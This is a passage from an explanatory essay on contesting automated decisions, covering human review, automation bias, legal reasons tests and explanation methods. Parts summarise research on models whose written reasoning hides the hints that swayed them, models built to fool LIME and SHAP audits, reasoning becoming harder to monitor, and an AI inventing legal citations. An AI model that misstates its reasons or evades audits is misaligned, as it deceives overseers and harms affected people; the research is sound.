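If a stranger's automated booking agent cancels a passenger's travel, she may find out only at the airport. The airline's records will probably show a valid login and a normal cancellation, so its staff may assume she cancelled the booking herself. She would have to persuade the airline to investigate before she could find out whom to complain about.

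The rights to contest a decision hardly apply to her. Article 22C covers significant decisions about a person, and the agent's user may not have made any decision about her. Article 86 of the AI Act binds only the "deployer" of a high-risk system, and the Act's definition of "deployer" excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose. If the user was a private individual arranging a holiday, the Act gives her no right to an explanation from him.

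Shi and DiFranzo suggest following each action by an agent through seven steps: the permission for it, the action itself, the record, the point at which somebody could have stopped it, an independent check of the result, repair, and the means of contesting it. A company may have good controls for most of these steps and still leave the affected person without help if one connection between them is missing. For example, an agent can restore a deleted file, but it can't make people forget a message it sent them.

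Only two of the 63 public documents clearly showed ways to undo or repair an action, though this count too covers only what developers publish.

Shi and DiFranzo say that an affected person may need to be told only which action involved her, what authority was claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to seek a correction. She doesn't need the agent's whole record, which may contain other people's private information. The airline is best placed to tell her this, because it has both her contact details and the login that the agent used. It could refuse to let an agent change a booking unless the agent's operator supplied a name and a complaints address. Without such arrangements, even a government can struggle to find out what an agent has done. The Australian government waited twelve weeks for OpenAI to tell it that an agent had entered its Medicare statistics portal.

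### Challenging a system together

Robodebt, the South African grant and Horizon all suggest that people need a way to challenge the system as well as the decisions made about them. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people subject to AI decisions should get an impartial review, with published timelines and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule behind it. Ordinary appeals usually correct only the outcome.

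A class action can pay for expertise that no single claimant could afford. In Idaho, about 4,000 disabled adults challenged a formula that the state used to set their care budgets. The state had called the formula a trade secret, but the claimants' lawyers obtained it, and their experts found that the state had discarded most of its data as unreliable and built the formula on the rest. In 2016 a federal court held that the state had violated the claimants' constitutional right to due process.

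Tribunals could also hear similar cases together. Michael Sant'Ambrogio and Adam Zimmerman proposed this for US agencies in *The Agency Class Action* (2012), citing a federal vaccine injury programme that had used a few test cases to deal with thousands of claims raising the same scientific question. A tribunal hearing appeals against the benefits agency could pick ten refusals based on old wage records and decide whether an old wage record is ever enough to refuse someone. The agency would then have to apply the answer to every refusal based on such a record.

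Europe already allows some collective action. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf, and EU countries may let such organisations act without anyone's instructions. The EU's law on representative actions, which lets approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers, has covered the AI Act since 27 July 2026, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex. It could help people refused a loan by a bank that used a model to decide, but someone seeking a state benefit is not normally a consumer.

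A collective ruling is less useful if the law limits who benefits from it. Section 27 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 sets such a limit for test cases that show officials have misunderstood the law. Other claimants affected by the same mistake can generally get the benefit only from the date of the ruling. This protects public money from large unexpected bills, but it also means that the longer it takes someone to win a test case, the more the government saves by not paying those claimants for the earlier period.

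Group cases can take years, which is too long for a claimant who can't pay this month's rent, and people in one group may have been refused for different reasons. A collective challenge should therefore be available in addition to the individual appeal. It also shouldn't depend on each person realising that the system made a mistake. If the benefits agency has logged the date of every wage record, it can find everyone it refused because of an old one and reopen their cases, even if they never appealed.

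## Does a human check correct the machine?

If the benefits agency hires officials to review every refusal before the letter goes out, the claimant with the outdated wage record may lose her safeguards under the GDPR. In return, an official is supposed to notice that she left her job in December. Whether she is better off depends on how often officials catch such errors.

The law understandably treats decisions differently depending on whether a person was involved. A person can see that a file makes no sense or ask about something the designers never considered, and a tribunal can question that person afterwards. But an organisation can add a person who does very little, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much involvement is enough.

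### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and erase entries she thought were wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

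Nobody disputed that software had produced the score. The Court read "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly enough to include the score. It found the effect on her significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. SCHUFA had therefore taken an automated decision, even though the bank made the final decision on the loan.

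The Court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

The ruling did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the score itself counts as the decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of what banks do. The case also involved separate companies, one producing the score and the other using it. Still, if officials at the benefits agency confirmed nearly every refusal the system proposed, a claimant could argue that the system's output was already the decision.

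### The British test

*SCHUFA* does not bind British courts, and the UK now has its own wording. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), another part of the regulator's draft guidance, gives five criteria for such involvement. The person should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
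- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits;
- take into account the data behind the output.

The ICO expects human involvement in every decision about a person. If an official checks one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen remain solely automated. Designing the system, entering the data, or reviewing a refusal after it has taken effect doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of what the official did.

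The draft may contain a loophole. In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a simple rule is not making a decision, because a person already made it when setting the rule, as when a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept. The benefits agency could argue that a savings limit works the same way, which would leave claimants above the limit without the safeguards even though no official saw their claims. The argument is weaker for the claimant with the old wage record, because the system had to choose between that record and a claim form that contradicted it. The ICO also treats an automatic assessment of benefit entitlement as a significant decision when it involves profiling.

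Many organisations seem to overestimate how much their staff contribute to decisions. The UK data protection regulator (ICO) found in *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, that most employers it dealt with believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools were making them. In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but she concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated even though she clicked the button herself. Applicants for the same job can therefore have different rights depending on whether someone properly considered them, and those nobody properly considered are usually the ones rejected.

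The guidance may still change. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and the ICO planned to publish a final version over the summer. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for leaving people out of such decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case, attributes the fine to the "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts. Software suspended drivers temporarily if it flagged them for suspected fraud or if their customer ratings were too low, and deactivated some permanently if their ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money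 through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions, but it accepts that Uber has now stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

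Uber disputes some of the facts. In a news report carried by Euronext, the company said that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number is relevant to the size of the fine, but it doesn't weaken the complaint of a driver who lost his income without anyone reviewing his case.

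Even if the fine survives the appeal, it will offer little guidance on how much checking is enough, because the regulator found no checking. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had a harder case in 2023, when Uber argued that its staff had reviewed suspected fraud before deactivating several drivers. The court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

### Do people defer to machines?

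Governments required human oversight of algorithms before they had much evidence that it worked. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people were largely unable to do what the policies required. He also thought the policies made it easier for agencies to justify using faulty algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it. Later experiments show that people's behavior is more complicated, but few agencies have produced the evidence Green called for.

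The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts with the help of performance predictions from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, gave the same result, but it also showed what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence: people were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from.

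The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not favour the algorithm either, and they showed no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. However, they compared a machine with a human expert, so a person who trusted both too much would have shown no bias.

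Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

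About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians both tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

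The overseers were not simply obeying a machine. In an earlier account of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2024), which belongs to the same research centre, wrote that they "largely ignored AI advice". This is compatible with the later finding, since people can follow two models equally often without following either very often. The overseers also had a reason to follow the generic model, which predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one (about 91% accuracy against 85%, though the researchers did not use a separate test set). In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

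Experiments with language models have found larger effects, perhaps because a model can write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, into two groups and gave them six written cases. Both groups could consult advice from a language model, which was correct for one group and contained deliberate errors in three of the cases for the other. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was about 85% with the correct advice and 73% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The study was small, but ignorance of medicine or AI is unlikely to explain the result.

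*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles and could ask an AI assistant for help. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they were doing improved their performance, but their accuracy still depended on whether the assistant was right. The puzzles are designed to have a tempting wrong answer, so the results may exaggerate the effect an assistant would have on decisions about benefits claims.

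None of these experiments reproduces the job of an official who checks refusals all day. That official may also have no better evidence than the system had. If her screen shows only wages of $520 a week, she will agree with the refusal however sceptical she is. To catch the mistake, she needs to see the claim form, which says the job ended in December, and have time to ask about it.

### A thousand hours of checking

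Suppose officials spend three minutes on each of the agency's 20,000 proposed refusals, or 1,000 hours in total. Suppose also that they reverse 25% of the wrong refusals and 1% of the right ones.

| | Before the check | Reversed | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Right refusals | 18,000 | 180 | 17,820 |
| Wrong grants | 800 | not checked | 980 |
| All errors | 2,800 | | 2,480 |

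The officials remove 500 errors and add 180, so the total falls by 320, from 2.8% of all decisions to about 2.5%. That is one fewer error for every three hours the officials work. Three-quarters of the people wrongly refused still get a refusal letter. The letter may now say that an official has reviewed the case, which could discourage some from appealing.

Correct refusals greatly outnumber wrong ones, so a small rise in the share of correct refusals that officials reverse adds many errors. If officials reversed 2.8% of them instead of 1%, they would add about as many errors as they removed. The check would then no longer make the agency's decisions more accurate, though the agency might still think it worthwhile, since wrongly refusing someone who can't pay the rent is usually worse than wrongly paying someone else.

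The agency could instead spend the same 1,000 hours on the 2,000 refusals with the oldest wage records. That allows half an hour for each, which is long enough to phone an employer. If half of those refusals were wrong and officials caught 80% of the mistakes, they would correct 800 instead of 500. The other 18,000 refusals would then be solely automated under the ICO's test, and those claimants would keep their safeguards. An agency that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to prefer a quick look at every refusal, even if that corrects fewer mistakes.

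### Monitoring the checkers

The simplest way to detect rubber-stamping is to count how often officials disagree with the system. The ICO favoured this as early as 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the AI and couldn't show that they had assessed its output. It also wanted reviewers to be confident that they could override the AI without being penalised.

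If staff very rarely change the machine's decisions, that is a warning that they may not be correcting its mistakes. Niklas and colleagues reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that when Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into categories that affected the help they received, clerks changed the category in fewer than one case in a hundred. The computer seems unlikely to have been right in all the other cases.

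A higher override rate doesn't show that officials are checking well. The officials in the example reverse 680 refusals, or 3.4%. If they had picked 680 refusals at random, the override rate would be the same, but only about 68 of the reversals would be corrections and 612 would be new mistakes. Total errors would rise by 544 instead of falling by 320. An agency that sets a target for overrides may get this result, because officials can meet the target without reading anything. A regulator has recommended monitoring overrides for years, but there is little sign that anyone has tested in a controlled trial whether it makes reviewers more accurate.

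The agency could measure the officials' accuracy directly by slipping 200 refusals it knows to be wrong into their queue and removing them before any letters go out. Officials who catch 25% of wrong refusals would reverse about 50 of these, and the estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points. The extra work would take only ten hours. The agency would also need to plant many more refusals it knows to be right, because 200 would produce only about two mistaken reversals.

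Airports already do something similar by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. Laboratory research suggests this could improve performance as well as measure it. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. Reading a benefits file differs from searching an image, so the agency would have to test whether the method works on those files. The ICO encourages this general kind of testing. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, it tells organisations to set out in a test plan how they will sample cases, what accuracy they want and how much error they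 will tolerate.

### Changing how people check

Some remedies, such as requiring written reasons, are meant to make officials think harder about each case. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-related errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or their accuracy. That supports making officials answerable for getting decisions right, which is a little different from making them write down reasons.

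A form can make disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged a mistake accepted more wrong suggestions. The benefits agency should expect the same if it requires reasons only when an official overrides the system. Requiring reasons in every case would remove this incentive to agree, but at two minutes a case it would add another 667 hours, and officials may soon learn to paste in a standard sentence.

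Another approach is to have the official decide before she sees the system's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs on 199 people (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021). As a group, the designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did, though participants liked them less. The benefit is not guaranteed. In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, Fogliato and colleagues found that those who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong (*Who Goes First?*, 2022).

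If officials had to decide before seeing the system's output, they would have to assess every claim from scratch, which removes much of the reason for automating. This approach makes most sense for a random sample. If an official decides 500 claims this way, the agency learns how often the official and the system disagree, and can investigate those cases thoroughly to find out which was right.

### A second AI as the checker

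AI systems cost much less than officials and don't get bored by repetitive work. There is good evidence that they can find mistakes in some kinds of work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code that another model had written. Reviewers preferred its criticism to that of human contractors in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The model also reported faults that didn't exist, though people working with it did so less often than the model alone.

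Two models may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

The same evidence can also mislead both systems. Suppose a second AI catches 80% of the mistakes it has the information to catch. If it could check every claimant's current employment, it would find 1,600 of the 2,000 wrong refusals. If it read only the agency's files, and the files gave no hint of the mistake in 1,500 cases, it would find 400. Giving the checker new information, such as a reply from the employer, is therefore likely to matter more than choosing a different vendor. Tests on computer code don't show how well any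 of this would work on benefit claims, so the agency would need to plant errors to test an AI checker too.

A second AI would not count as human involvement under the ICO's criteria, however accurate it was. An agency that used one might owe its claimants more safeguards than an agency with hurried officials, even if it made fewer mistakes. That seems right, because if both systems wrongly refuse a claimant, she will still need a person to look at her case.

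## Can a reviewer test a machine's reasons?

The reviewer will want to know why the system refused the claimant. Once they know, they can apply a reasons test, checking whether the grounds for the decision were true, relevant and sufficient. Courts have long tested officials' decisions this way, mostly by reading what the officials wrote. This is harder when one program makes the decision and another writes the letter explaining it.

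### What courts ask of officials

American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency actually relied on. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, was considering plans to reorganise it. Other preferred shareholders would receive stock in the new company, but the SEC made the managers give up these shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. The SEC found no fraud and said it was only applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

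The Court held that those principles did not forbid managers to buy their own company's shares. The SEC then argued that its experience with reorganisations justified a stricter rule. This might have been a good reason, but the SEC hadn't relied on it when making the order, so the Court sent the case back. The SEC reconsidered, gave its experience and the purposes of the statute as its reasons, and reached the same result. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order, so the managers did not get the stock.

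Judges are more lenient with legislatures and lower courts than with agencies. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court can uphold a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons. But Congress has left certain judgements to agencies alone, and a court that supplied better reasons would be making the agency's decision for it. The argument seems at least as strong for automated decisions. If a lawyer thinks of a good ground two years after a refusal, perhaps nobody with the power to decide the claim ever considered it.

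An agency's reasons must also connect the evidence to its choice. In *State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a road safety agency's decision to scrap a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Manufacturers had planned to install detachable belts, which the agency doubted would do much good. The agency still thought airbags worked, but it did not discuss requiring them alone. The Court found no "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It would normally also reject a decision if the agency relied on factors that Congress had not intended, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicted its own evidence. Lawyers defending the decision raised several objections to airbags, but the Court refused to consider them because the agency had not raised them.

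In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to begin their review with the decision-maker's reasons. An official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man whose parents were Russian spies. The court held that an official must actually justify a decision to the person it affects, even if the outcome is justifiable. The reasons don't have to be perfect, and courts may read them in light of the evidence and the agency's published policies. But an agency can't give someone poor reasons and then defend its decision with internal records the person never saw.

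Standard letters often fall short of this. *Reasonableness Review*, caselaw.ninja's set of extracts from *Vavilov*, includes the judges' warning that reasons which only repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and state a conclusion rarely help a court understand a decision.

Some automated refusals contain no reasons. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli discusses a hypothetical case, based on a Dutch one, in which a restaurant owner applies online for pandemic aid. She sees a message that she isn't eligible, and she can't correct or resubmit the form on the website. Conticelli thinks a refusal with no reasons and no hearing would probably be open to review, but the owner would never learn whether a clerical error had caused the refusal.

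The benefits claimant is better off because the agency's log shows that the system did not use her claim form. She could argue, as in *State Farm*, that the agency overlooked an important part of the problem, and a court could agree with her without understanding the software.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation of an automated decision gives the cause of the output, while a justification shows why the output was right. The agency can fully explain why it refused the claim, since the claimant's recorded wage was over the limit. But it can't justify the refusal, because she no longer had the job.

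Suppose the agency also uses a statistical model that nobody can interpret, and the model refuses a man who earns $900 a week. His payslips justify the refusal. But the agency can't explain why the model refused him, since it may have reacted to his wages, his postcode or a gap in his employment history. A tribunal that decided his claim afresh would refuse him too. A court that insisted on the actual grounds might send the case back, as in *Chenery*, and he would probably lose again.

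"We refused your claim because you earn $900 a week" makes two assertions. The first is that the claimant earns $900 a week and that this is too much, which anyone can check against the payslips and the rules. The second is that these earnings caused the refusal, which the payslips can't show. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output. A refusal is unsound if its stated ground is false, whatever caused it. Even when the ground is true, a person or program may have found it afterwards to justify a decision made for other reasons.

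### One refusal, explained in three ways

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes transparent systems, whose workings a person can follow, from opaque ones, which need a separate method to explain each decision afterwards. The agency's earnings rule is transparent. Suppose it sets a weekly limit of $400, plus $130 for each dependent child, and refuses anyone whose recorded wage is higher. The claimant has no children and a recorded wage of $520.

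The simplest explanation is the rule itself. Her limit was $400 and the recorded wage was $520, so the system refused her. She can check the arithmetic and see which figure to dispute. A reviewer who reads the rule can also see that it doesn't account for the age of the wage record.

A complex model has no simple rule that a reviewer can read, so researchers use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a result. One common method, LIME, makes many small changes to a case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, calculates how much each input moved the case's result away from a typical one.

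The earnings rule is simple enough to do this by hand. The recorded wage is $120 above the claimant's limit. Compare her with someone who has one child and earns $300, which is $230 below that person's limit of $530. The gap between the two results is $350, of which $220 comes from the difference in wages and $130 from the claimant having no child. A different comparison gives a very different answer:

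| Person used for comparison | Gap between the two results | Due to wages | Due to having no children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $300, one child | $350 | $220 (63%) | $130 (37%) |
| Earns $500, two children | $280 | $20 (7%) | $260 (93%) |

Both calculations are correct, but the claimant's wage was the main reason for the refusal in the first and hardly mattered in the second. An agency that reports "the main factor" without stating the comparison behind it has told her very little. Neither calculation could reveal that the wage record was 104 days old, because the method only divides responsibility among the inputs the rule uses.

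A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell recommended this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because people can understand it without knowing how the system works. All of these are true of the claimant:

- If her recorded wage had been $120 a week lower, she would have qualified.
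- If she had had one dependent child, she would have qualified.
- If the system had used her claim form instead of the wage record, she would have qualified.
- If the agency had obtained an up-to-date wage record, she would have qualified.

The first makes it look as though she earned too much, and the second as though her household was too small. Only the last two point to the agency's mistake. The agency could include only the first in its letter without writing anything false. A reviewer should therefore ask what would have happened if the agency had used other sources or settings, as well as if the claimant's circumstances had been different.

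Explanations produced after a decision can also affect whom people blame. Lima and colleagues argue that such explanations can make affected people seem to have had control over a result when they had none. For example, "If your wage had been lower" sounds like something the claimant could have arranged. The researchers also argue that a system which seems to give its own reasons may attract blame that belongs to its developers, and they recommend transparent systems instead. Their argument is partly speculative, but it gives an agency another reason to use a readable rule where one works about as well.

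A vendor can also deliberately make attribution misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real cases. The models detected the artificial cases that these methods create and did not discriminate on those, so the explanations could point to a harmless factor instead of race. A reviewer should be reluctant to rely on an explanation tool from the system's vendor, and should test the system on real files.

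### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can write its reasons in ordinary sentences, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The text may leave out what changed the answer, even though it looks like the kind of record a court would want.

Judges are not well placed to test a machine's reasons. Caputo writes that when judges examine the substance of an agency's decision, they often ask whether it was plausible rather than correct. Plausible reasons used to be some evidence that an official had thought about the case, because writing them took work, but a language model can produce them for any refusal in seconds.

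The early evidence comes from models that are now long out of date. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. In their written explanations, the models almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion, and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

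Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which were trained to reason at length, on the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and another was the answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers took this as evidence that it had used the hint, and checked whether it had mentioned doing so in its written reasoning.

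On average, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Claude's unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than its faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When the researchers trained a model further by rewarding correct answers, faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

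Suppose the benefits agency's files contain caseworkers' notes, and a remark such as "probably another fraud" tips a language model towards refusal in 1,000 cases. If the model's written reasoning disclosed the remark's influence in 25% of them, a reviewer who read all the reasoning would find 250 cases and miss 750. The reasoning in those 750 might contain good arguments about income and savings.

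The 25% figure covers only cases in which a hint changed the answer, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of all machine reasoning is false. A model that leaves out the hint may still have used the other steps it describes. The hints were also easy to use without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found later in 2025 that when a clue was too complicated for a model to use without written working, the working nearly always showed that the model had used it. This suggests that written reasoning is more useful to a reviewer checking a long calculation than to one looking for a simple prejudice.

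In *Lie to Me* (2026), Richard Young gave similar hints to 12 models that anyone can download. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 40% to 90% of cases. The models acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, and the final answer is usually all that would go into a letter. An agency that keeps only the letter may therefore discard the fuller account of the model's reasons. Some companies also show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may leave out more.

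*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) is more encouraging. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, told models to solve problems while following instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed these instructions in only 2.7% of cases, compared with 62% for instructions about its final answer. Models that can barely control their reasoning are unlikely to be tailoring it to an auditor, though they may still leave things out.

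This may not last, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. A faithfulness rate applies only to the model and kind of question it was measured on, so the benefits agency could not assume that it still held after an upgrade. The agency would have to plant hints in its own files, such as a caseworker's unfounded remark, and measure how often the model's stated reasons mention the hints it used.

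### A directive that did not exist

Reviewers can sometimes reject a machine's reasons without knowing what caused the decision. In March 2026 the Israeli Supreme Court ruled on a claim by a parent whose child, who has special needs, had been refused transport by the city of Ramat Gan. The city cited an education ministry directive and several court judgments to justify the refusal. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Верховный суд запретил государству делегировать ИИ принятие решений по обращениям граждан*, a report in Russian, neither the directive nor the judgments existed.

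The city repeated such references in its court filings. After the parent pointed out the errors, the city filed a reply that quoted a position the Supreme Court had never taken. The Court ordered the city to pay the parent 30,000 shekels.

Justice Noam Sohlberg, the Court's deputy president, thought invented sources were especially dangerous in letters to the public. A judge or opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, but the parent of a disabled child may not know where to look. Most people who receive a refusal full of legal references can't check them and accept it, so such a decision is unlikely to reach a court.

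Justice Gila Canfy-Steinitz added that an authority which leaves a decision to an AI platform may in some cases be unlawfully giving up its own power to decide. In her view, a formal human check would not be enough; people should be involved from the system's design and training onwards, and whoever checks its output must be competent to do so and must examine the substance. The remarks reported by NEWSru.co.il are narrower than its headline, which says the Court banned the state from delegating such decisions to AI.

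The reasons in this case were easy to test because the stated grounds were false. Nobody needed to establish whether the software invented the directive before the city decided or afterwards, when someone was looking for arguments to support the decision. The false citations don't show that the child was entitled to transport, since there might have been a real rule against it. An agency can easily prevent this kind of error by having a program look up every citation before a letter goes out, but that program would not detect that a real directive was irrelevant to the case.

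### What European law requires of an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what people can demand under the GDPR. A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

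An Austrian court ruled this explanation inadequate, and CK then asked another court in Vienna to enforce the ruling. That court's expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the assessor gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. So that she could check all this, the expert also wanted the assessor to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

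The EU judges, by contrast, held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is complicated. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the system used and, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the system used them.

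The judges suggested that a counterfactual might be enough in a case like this, with the company telling CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is practical, but much depends on which counterfactual the company chooses, as the benefits claimant's four examples show. A national court could reasonably ask for several.

The word "actually" in the ruling amounts to a legal demand for a faithful explanation. Dun & Bradstreet could not satisfy it by describing an equal weighting that would have produced a good score. If the assessment that led to the refusal gave a different result, the company had to explain how it reached that result. A language model's fluent account of a decision would also fail if it described a process that the system had not followed.

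CK can't easily check whether an explanation is faithful, and the company claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's personal data. Austrian law had excluded access as a general rule whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow this.

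This compromise is sensible because it takes the final decision about secrecy away from the company. It works only if the authority or court has the time and skill to examine a scoring system, and CK has to trust its findings. By the time of the EU ruling, she had waited more than five years since the first Austrian judgment in her favour, in October 2019.

The ruling may help benefit claimants as well as customers. The GDPR's right to an explanation, unlike its right to contest a decision, isn't limited to decisions based on a contract or consent. A claimant in the EU who was refused by an automated system could therefore ask for an explanation even if a statute authorised the automation, unless national law had validly restricted the right.

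### Do people know their own reasons?

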